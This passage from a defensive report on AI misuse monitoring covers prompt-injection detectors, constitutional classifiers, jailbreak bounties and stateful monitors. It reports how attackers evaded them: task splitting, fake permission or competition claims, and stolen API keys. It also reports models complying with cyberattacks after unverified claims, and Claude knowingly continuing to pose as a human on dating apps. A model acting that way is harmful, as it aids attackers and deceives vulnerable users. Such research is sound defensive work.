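Dang found the same problem with a detector that blocks unfamiliar behaviour. After a fifth of an agent's tools were replaced, the detector caused 24% of legitimate tasks to fail. The failure rate fell to 3.8% once a person had approved 350 of the new action sequences, which was estimated to take almost nine hours. That is manageable for an occasional update, but an operator who changes tools every week might be tempted to approve new sequences without checking them closely. Each careless approval adds to what an attacker can do without triggering an alert.

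### From one benchmark to another

In their third test, Abbasi and colleagues applied the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a standard benchmark for prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 tasks for the agent, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security tests, in which the agent comes across planted instructions while it works.

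AgentDojo checks whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They also warned that it is very easy to build a defence against any fixed set of attacks, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new ones. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a monitor on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so a defence can't do well by ignoring them all.

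Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on recordings of five language models on AgentDojo, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 normal ones. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, so the task was learnable.

The detector that read the full text had an AUROC of 0.999 when trained and tested within AgentDrift, 0.996 within AgentDojo, and 0.520 when trained on one and tested on the other. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the normal ones, and a rule that only searched for those phrases scored 0.998. In AgentDrift, each category of record had its own template, which left traces throughout the text. The detector had learned to recognise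 patterns left by the way the researchers produced their data, so it would be no use against an attack without those patterns.

Some detectors also depended on a feature that an attacker controls, and their detection rates dropped sharply when Abbasi and colleagues altered it. The researchers did not test whether the altered attacks would still have worked on an agent.

One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did perform well on AgentDojo without having been trained on either benchmark. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It leaves out the results of tool calls, so the model never reads the instructions planted in them. With Llama 3.3 70B as the language model, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. However, Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have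 refined it with that benchmark in mind.

The monitor still raised too many alerts. Its standard rule, which flags a session if any single action looks wrong, caught 90.0% of hijacked sessions but also flagged 17.3% of normal ones. At a 2% attack rate, fewer than one alert in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, false positives fell to 3.8% and precision rose to 32%, with a wide margin of error because there were so few normal sessions. But on AgentDrift, the same model flagged 31.3% of legitimate sessions, and its precision was only 5.4%. A better language model can evidently make the monitor far more usable on one kind of work without helping on another, so an operator has to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

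AlignmentCheck probably transferred between domains because it compares actions with a stated purpose. Normal sequences of calls differ between a bank and a clinic, but in both, a detector can check whether a payment relates to the user's request. This comparison makes imitation harder for an outsider who plants instructions, because the resulting action has to fit the request of a user the outsider may know nothing about. It gives no protection when the user is the attacker, because a fraudulent refund serves that user's goal.

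### Attackers who adapt

The attackers in Abbasi and colleagues' study could plant text for the agent to read, but they did not adjust it to the detector, so the study's figures describe an easier case for the detector. Imitation lowers the detection rate but does not change the false-positive rate, because honest users behave as before. If attackers halved the basic detector's detection rate, it would catch about eight of the 20 attacks in 1,000 sessions and still raise 188 false alerts, or 24 for each true one. If attacks looked exactly like legitimate sessions, its precision would fall to 2%.

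Dang tested a detector called Praetor against adaptive attackers. Praetor learns from records of normal activity which tools an agent may call next, based on up to three earlier calls, and which values each call may contain. Numbers must fall within a learned range, text must be close in meaning to earlier examples, and some values must match a known one exactly. Praetor checks each call before it takes effect and blocks any that doesn't fit. In Dang's example, an agent that normally reads a support ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email cannot send the email straight after reading the ticket.

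Praetor cut the success rate of ordinary attacks on three agents with structured jobs from 79.0% to 2.2%, compared with 12.8% for a firewall that mostly judged each call separately. With Praetor, attacks succeeded more often against two agents with more open-ended jobs, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research assistant. This supports the idea that detectors are more effective when an agent's scope is narrow. Praetor caused 2 of 100 legitimate tasks to fail when it learned from 500 normal records, and the share fell to 0.2% when it learned from 5,000.

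The adaptive attackers rarely succeeded. Those who had seen part of the customer-service agent's normal records succeeded in at most 0.8% of attempts, even when they had seen 90% of the records. Attackers who could make a limited number of trial calls and observe which ones Praetor blocked succeeded in 1.2% of attempts. They learned most of the permitted order of tools this way, but the limits on values stopped them, so keeping the permitted sequences secret evidently contributed little to the defence.

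In a further test, Praetor was weaker when it judged text only by its closeness in meaning to earlier examples, and 18% of adversarially altered inputs passed. Exact matching for sensitive values reduced this to 0.4%, provided the operator had identified every value that needed it. Dang notes that the 18% rate still applies to any value the operator missed.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a single study whose design may have inflated them. The normal records and the attacks came from two different benchmarks, so Praetor may have blocked some attacks because of differences between the benchmarks, a problem that also affected the detectors trained on AgentDrift. In the customer-service test, 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data failed because they needed a tool that never appeared in the agent's normal records. The attackers were automated programs with fixed budgets,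 and Dang assumed that nobody had tampered with the records Praetor learned from.

Dang considers the main remaining threat to be an attack that stays entirely within the learned profile, using familiar tools in a familiar order with permitted values. The trial calls tested how easily an attacker could force a harmful value past the limits. They provide less evidence about harmful actions whose values are ordinary, such as a $40 refund to the wrong customer.

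## Tests of monitors that look for harmful use

Some monitors look for harm directly, such as help with building a weapon, whatever the deployment is for. They don't need a profile of normal use, and they have an advantage when the harm is in the answer. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent can word the request like a chemistry student's, but the answer must contain the instructions to be useful, and a classifier can check the answer as well as the request.

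### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed tests of such classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Its rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals.

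A language model without safety training then writes requests for each kind of content, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software varies these examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and applying known methods of getting past safeguards. The researchers also include harmless material from contractors so the classifiers learn what ordinary requests look like. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

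The finished system has two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The testers had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as the unprotected model's.

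One tester seemed to succeed, but this was because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised an alert. An operator therefore has to test the software that acts on the alerts as well as the classifier.

The prototype refused many more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. However, the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the strict prototype, not on the later version with these modest increases in refusals and computing.

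### Reading the answer together with the request

The classifier that read the answers did not see the requests, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the conversation. The new system was harder to get past but used about 50% more compute.

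To reduce computation, the monitor works in two stages. A lightweight classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive one, which decides whether to refuse. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each adds only a little computing time and the user never notices it.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which uses the activations that the protected model computes anyway. During a month of real traffic it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system combines the two scores:

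final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone in tests on recorded attacks. The two tended to make different mistakes, more so than two classifiers of different sizes did. This fits the older advice to combine detectors that observe different things.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk flaw whenever a tester used one method to get answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

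| System | High-risk flaws | Testers' attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, little enough to run it on every conversation.

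The gain in resistance is less certain because testers found so few flaws. At the first system's rate, they would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts. If each find were independent of the others, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

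The new design also explains only part of the low refusal rate. The first study reported that its design raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but the researchers' later version of that design refused only 0.073% of traffic. At the final system's rate of 0.05%, it would refuse five of the shop's 10,000 weekly requests. That rate includes correct refusals, but a shop would hardly ever get a request about nerve agents, so nearly all five would be mistakes.

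Getting past the classifiers also had a drawback for attackers, as it did for people who disguised quiz questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two of the methods that had worked against the first system. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the gap between those two figures suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

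### Error rates of an open guard model

Companies that run other models can download a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests or answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one built on Anthropic's method, with 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the training data include harmless requests on the same subject with similar vocabulary, so the model cannot rely on alarming words.

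Over seven benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. A version with five times as many parameters wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless requests. At the smaller version's rate, the shop's 9,900 legitimate requests a week would produce about 426 false alarms, compared with the five refusals above. But Anthropic measured refusals on ordinary traffic, whereas guard-model benchmarks contain many harmless requests that mention dangerous subjects. A shop would probably see fewer false alarms than the benchmarks suggest, though a clinic or a security company might not.

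A guard model's error rates can vary widely between tests. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested 35 open guard models on the same suite. Their own model wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in normal spelling, about 13% of a set that included altered spelling and lettering, and 26.8% of harmless cases over the whole suite. It missed 15.6% of harmful cases. They did not test attackers who adapt to the guard or conversations with a long history. HaloGuard 1.0 reads only the request, so it cannot use the answer to catch harm it missed in the request.

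### A wider safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests, but Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers block many more harmless requests than its earlier ones. Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user, so a false positive led to a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

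Much of the increase was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to also trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and that it made this margin much wider for Fable 5. A harmful request then has to look very clearly safe, not just somewhat legitimate, to get through. Many bypasses also reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic says this was true of a bypass that Amazon researchers found in June, because Fable 5 gave them only one attack demonstration and every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce it.

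Classifiers with a wide safety margin also flag legitimate requests. Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier to block the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. For biology, Anthropic initially blocked almost everything, then in August released a classifier retrained on rewritten rules with more detailed exceptions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic kept a wide margin for cybersecurity in the later Fable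 5.1, which has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but triggers the classifier more often than Claude Opus 5 does.

Over 1,000 hours of bounty testing before the release of Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

In some fields, better training cannot remove the overlap between legitimate and harmful use. A security professional testing a client's network does many of the same things as an attacker breaking into it. Anthropic writes, in its list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A classifier that reads only the request cannot reliably check either, so Anthropic blocks both kinds of use until it has better ways to restrict access to users it knows. It expects the same difficulty in biology, where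 it says skilled actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

### Harm spread over many requests

A harmful project can consist of requests that other people make every day for legitimate reasons. A classifier that reads these requests one at a time would be right to allow each one, and lowering its blocking threshold would mainly stop legitimate users.

The shop has a simple version of this problem. A single claim that a parcel never arrived is routine, and the assistant should handle it. Twelve such claims from one customer in two months warrant a closer look, even if each is worded normally. Only a stateful monitor can find this pattern, because the evidence is in the combination of claims.

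A first step in detecting harmful use is to assess the whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude does this after each of its answers. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

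With Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so harm that both missed does not lower them. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of its value. But an assessment of one conversation cannot take account of what the same user asked in earlier conversations.

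### A monitor that remembers each user

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested stateful monitors, which follow a user across conversations. To find harmful questions that an attacker would need a strong model to answer, they generated thousands of candidates. They kept those that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that strong models without such refusals answered the same way. This left 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

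The attacker in the benchmark has a weak model that will help with anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. GPT-5 gave the correct answer to about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly. The weak model answered about half correctly when it sent GPT-5 a series of harmless-looking requests and used the replies. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

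A classifier could not reliably identify harmful use from single requests. Llama Guard 3, an open guard model, had an AUROC of 0.60 at distinguishing requests that helped answer a refused question from similar requests that helped answer a permitted one. Brown and colleagues raised this to 0.76 by training the model on a fifth of the data. The same training raised its AUROC on jailbreak prompts from 0.71 to 0.89. Jailbreak prompts are easier to recognise because they still contain the harmful question in some form.

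Their stateful monitor uses the trained Llama Guard to give each request a suspicion score and keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old the requests are. With every new request, a language model reads the kept ones, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system denies all further requests from that user.

A monitor that kept a user's most suspicious requests did better than a simpler one that read only the most recent. The simpler monitor worked well when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful. It failed when most were harmless, because the few relevant ones soon dropped out of its memory. The detectors of the 1990s, which used a window of six system calls, had the same weakness.

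The better memory helped the larger model more. It raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, which has eight billion parameters. Recognising a common purpose behind 30 requests evidently takes more ability than scoring a single request, so current models, which are much stronger than Llama 3, may gain more from the same memory.

If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.71 would have to flag roughly 52% of harmless users to catch 80% of harmful ones. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.86 would have to flag roughly 25%, which is still far too many legitimate users to lock out.

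However, the harmless users in this test were unusually hard to distinguish from attackers, because all their requests came from technical questions about hazardous biology that leading models answer without objection. A shop's customers would look far less suspicious. But an assistant for biology laboratories would normally serve users like those in the test, and its narrow scope would make monitoring harder because everyone asks about the same subjects as the attacker.

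Brown and colleagues found that the false-positive rate still rose significantly for every classifier they considered when harmful users made mostly harmless requests. Frequent users are probably more likely to be wrongly flagged, because someone who makes 400 requests has more chances than someone who makes ten to produce a few that look suspicious together. A false positive is also more serious than with a single-request classifier, because the user loses access to the whole service. An operator could reduce wrongful blocks by having a person review the 30 requests first.

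This monitoring depends on identifying which requests come from the same person, and the benchmark assumes that the provider can trace them to one stable account. A person with several accounts has a separate, shorter record in each. Brown and colleagues reply that extra accounts take an attacker time and money, particularly if each needs its own payment method or proof of identity, and that moving between accounts may look unusual. They did not measure how often a provider could link accounts correctly. Wrong links could cause members of a family, or employees who share a company login, to fall under suspicion because of each other's requests.

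### Whether the alert comes in time

Harmful use of an agent often ends in an irreversible action, such as sending stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore measures both whether and when monitors raise an alert. The benchmark, from the University of Oxford, contains about 6,200 action records. Some show a user spreading a harmful goal over several requests. Others, based on AgentDojo runs, show an agent encountering planted instructions. The benchmark also includes harmless counterparts and records in which the agent refuses.

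The 17 monitor set-ups differ in how much of the record they read, how often they give a score and what they judge. Some judge whether the content of the conversation, including the requests and other messages, is harmful as a whole. Others read the same text but judge only what the agent is doing. The results below are for four of the 17 set-ups, all using the open model Gemma 4. The detection rates and the shares of alerts raised in time are measured with at most 10% false positives.

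| What the monitor reads and judges | Spread harm: AUROC | Spread harm: detected | Spread harm: first alert in time | Injection: AUROC | Injection: first alert in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message, judged as an action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| Whole record so far, judged by content | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | none possible |
| Whole record so far, judged by action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
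| Selected quotations from the record, judged in a second step | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |

The monitor that judged content was slightly better than the others at detecting spread harm, but it did no better than chance on prompt injection. Even at its strictest threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless injection records. This is largely because all the harmless records in that part of the benchmark also contain a planted instruction, which the agent ignored. A monitor that reacts to the instruction therefore flags both harmful and harmless records. The monitors that judged actions used the only difference between the two, which is what the agent did next. The content monitor would probably have scored higher if the harmless records had contained no planted instructions, as is the case for most records in a real shop.

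Memory mattered less here than in the Pennsylvania benchmark. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message still had an AUROC of 0.90 on spread harm, presumably because an agent that carries out a harmful plan eventually does something visibly harmful, whereas a person who only collects answers can combine them where the monitor can't see. Reading the whole record still reduced the share of harmful records that the monitor missed from 22% to 6%.

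To judge timing, Pramod and colleagues mark an interval in each harmful record, which they call the harm window. It opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and closes at X, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If the monitor's first alert comes at message t, it is in time when

E ≤ t ≤ X

In one record, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 25 or 60 counts as timely. An alert at message 71 is too late to prevent the loss, and an alert at message 1 comes before the agent has done anything wrong.

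An ordinary detection rate gives credit for all of these alerts. It is the sum of three shares:

detection rate = early + in time + late

This is how monitors with an AUROC of about 0.95 could time their alerts correctly in at most half of the cases where harm was spread out. Nearly all the mistimed alerts were early. Timing was much better in the injection records because everything before the planted instruction was harmless, so there was little to trigger an early alert.

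Some early alerts are useful. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps and only one came before anything harmful had appeared. When they also accepted alerts up to four messages before the window, the share counted as on time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they tried. If the user goes on to cause harm, an operator would rather have the alert at message 20 than at message 60. But a reviewer at message 20 may find little to justify blocking the user, and may dismiss the alert.

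Records in which the agent refused show the risk of acting automatically on early alerts. These records were identical to harmful ones until the agent refused. Even when it refused at its first opportunity to do harm, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the records with most of the language models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm followed. An operator might disagree, since the user had asked for something harmful and may try again. But the monitors were meant to judge the agent's actions, and the agent was right to refuse.

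The timing figures are approximate. The language model that ran most of the monitors also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. Other language models marked where the harm began, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 records checked. The researchers also set the thresholds to give the best timing on the test records. Setting them on separate records lowered the share of spread harm caught in time by about 12 percentage points on average. The main results do not cover attackers who adapt to the monitor.

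### The privacy cost of remembering

A monitor that looks for harm spread over ordinary requests has to store every user's ordinary requests, because the operator cannot know in advance whose will matter. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that their high AUROCs do not show that such monitors are ready to block real traffic.

Since the release of Fable 5, Anthropic has required that all traffic on its most capable models, including that of business customers, be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. It has promised to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that businesses now have to consider the exceptions to the 30-day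 limit and the possibility of a government seeing the data. The limit is a compromise, because the early records of an attack that takes three months will usually have been deleted by the time it ends.

The monitor in the Pennsylvania benchmark can keep only each user's 30 most suspicious requests and discard the rest. That greatly reduces the stored text, but what remains is likely to be the most sensitive part, since an innocent person's most suspicious requests may be about an overdose, a violent partner or an illness. An operator could also store short verdicts like those from self-assessment and delete the conversations, although a reviewer would then have less evidence to clear someone who was wrongly flagged.

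## What has been seen in real misuse

AI companies also use the conversations they store to investigate misuse, and several publish what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes espionage, fraud, weapons development and other operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models, so the cases do not test the wide safety margin introduced with Fable 5.

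### Harmful work presented as ordinary work

One account belonged to a business that presented its product as a defence against disinformation. Anthropic linked the business to a technology company in Istanbul and found that it was selling election manipulation, mainly in Malaysia. The operators used Claude to build software that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, to target voters in all 222 constituencies, and to write dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some requests fully or partly, once after recognising a dossier as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building much the same thing. Anthropic's internal detection eventually found the account, and Anthropic saw no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities.

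The case closest to a scope-restricted deployment involved an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio's system prompt gave Claude a single job and looked like the prompt of any role-play or companion service. No single conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to the persona or believed it was human.

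Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, such as when a user disclosed a serious illness, it recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. A better model might have stopped in those cases. For the rest, a monitor would have needed to see the apps' advertising and payment system, which were outside the conversations. Most of the studio's accounts were tied to proxy networks, which resell access and hide where the traffic comes from. Anthropic notes that its checks for account abuse often catch such accounts, and those checks do not depend on how the conversations look.

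One of the few refusal rates in the report comes from the case of an Iranian operator who developed malware through free accounts. Claude refused 90% of the operator's direct, openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the operator broke the work into small pieces that each looked like routine web development, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those requests. Lei and colleagues found a similar gap between plain and reworded quiz questions.

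A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hid what the software was for, and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

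Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the report from outside tips. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner flagged an account that produced material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the text looked like the work of a local journalist, but its author was a Russian speaker who coordinated with Russian state media. People who study the station were better placed to discover this than a classifier that reads drafts. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a Kenyan operator returning to its own platform.

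### Bare claims of permission

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The false claim let the group avoid detection long enough to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity, which is the kind of evidence a stateful monitor uses, eventually exposed it.

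Google saw a similar case, in which an attacker asked its Gemini model for help finding weaknesses on a system that someone had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it helped once the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, where security enthusiasts attack practice systems. The attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, according to Google, the attacker had links to China, and Google acted against it and strengthened Gemini's safeguards.

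An AI developer can see only what happens on its own service. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini and five colleagues at Cisco Talos (2026) examined prompt logs that coding assistants from several companies had left on attackers' machines. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated tricks. The models' objections did little to stop attackers, whichever company had made the model.

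*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) gives more detail on the Talos findings. Many attackers claimed to own the systems they were targeting, and others described their work as part of a competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The models often didn't ask for proof. One inexperienced operator built a tool for flooding websites with traffic and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected only after supplying the basic functions.

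In another case, a model first judged a bulk-mail operation to be close to phishing. It reversed that judgment when the operator claimed that the recipients were the operator's own users, and it added a justification the operator had not offered. The dataset names and the documented history of the operator's domain both contradicted that justification. This failure looks easier to fix than most, because the model could have checked the claim against the material it was working on. A plausible claim is much harder to judge when nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

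Talos belongs to Cisco, which sells security products and so benefits when customers believe that the models' own safeguards are weak. But the developers have reported the same pattern in their own models, which does not serve their interests. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused, but for whom it wrote pieces of code that they probably assembled into malware elsewhere. OpenAI considered these pieces "not inherently malicious" and found no evidence that the code gave the criminals abilities unavailable from public sources.

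The developers agree less about how much this assistance helps attackers. Anthropic now describes lone operators running campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use. OpenAI's finding dates from October 2025 and concerns one group, so it offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

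### When a tester and an attacker send the same request

Models accept claims of permission partly because many such claims are true. Biasini and colleagues regard the overlap between requests from security testers and requests from attackers as the main current difficulty for safeguards.

How much a claim of permission should count depends on who makes it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attacker after the claim = odds before × P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | tester)

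Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to probe a network, and 950 are testers and 50 are attackers (these numbers are invented). If 60% of the testers and 10% of the attackers claim to have permission, only five of the 575 people who do are attackers, or 0.9%, so the claim is a good reason to help. If all the attackers learn to make the claim, they make 50 of 620 claims, or 8%. That is more than their 5% share of all requests, so the claim becomes a slight reason for suspicion.

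The attacker who reused the competition pretext for weeks shows how quickly this learning can happen. The model then faces the trade-off in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. If it keeps treating the claim as it did before, it will help nearly every attacker who makes it, but if it ignores the claim, it will have to refuse the testers as well unless it has other evidence.

In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's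 operator regained access within days and later redirected biology questions to more permissive models. The research went ahead even though the classifier had blocked every one of the original exchanges.

In a case that the classifiers did not block, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus, but knowing what a gene does could also help someone preserve or enhance its effect. Two further cases involved toxins that might become either medicines or weapons. The classifier let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot permit the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, and it favours verified access for professionals.

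The investigators could not determine what these scientists intended, even though they had far more information than a classifier does, including thousands of messages in one case and details about accounts and institutions. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. All of them had evaded its regional restrictions, which is a reason to ban an account but is weak evidence about whether the research was dangerous. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An operator that treated a link to such an institution as proof of misuse would have been wrong about most of them.

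### What the record leaves out

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological security, welcomed Anthropic's openness. Its *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* finds it most encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts the company describes. However, a company can only describe operations it has noticed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, cases reach its investigators through detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Misuse that escapes all four does not appear in the record. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Such a large sample can show what detected attackers do, but not what share of attackers the company detects.

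Some attackers are hard to detect because they use a legitimate customer's identity. A French-speaking activist ran a campaign of attacks on European political parties and media using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the AI company. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic discovered this campaign, but similar ones may still look like a customer's ordinary traffic.

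Logs from attackers' machines are biased in the opposite direction. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves a short log and may never attack anyone, so researchers have little reason to look at that person's computer. An invented example shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Out of 1,000 people who ask for help with an attack, 100 get it and 900 are refused and give up. Researchers find the logs of 60% of the people who succeeded and 1% of those who gave up. The developer detects 20% of the people who succeeded and 50% of those who gave up, because refused requests attract attention.

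| Evidence | Got help | Refused | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Logs that researchers find | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Accounts that the developer detects | 20 | 450 | 4% |

Talos could therefore be right that the safeguards did little in the logs it collected, even if Claude refused nine in ten of one operator's open requests, as Anthropic reported. Neither finding would measure the success rate among all attackers. Published reports add a further bias because companies select the most striking of the cases they detect.

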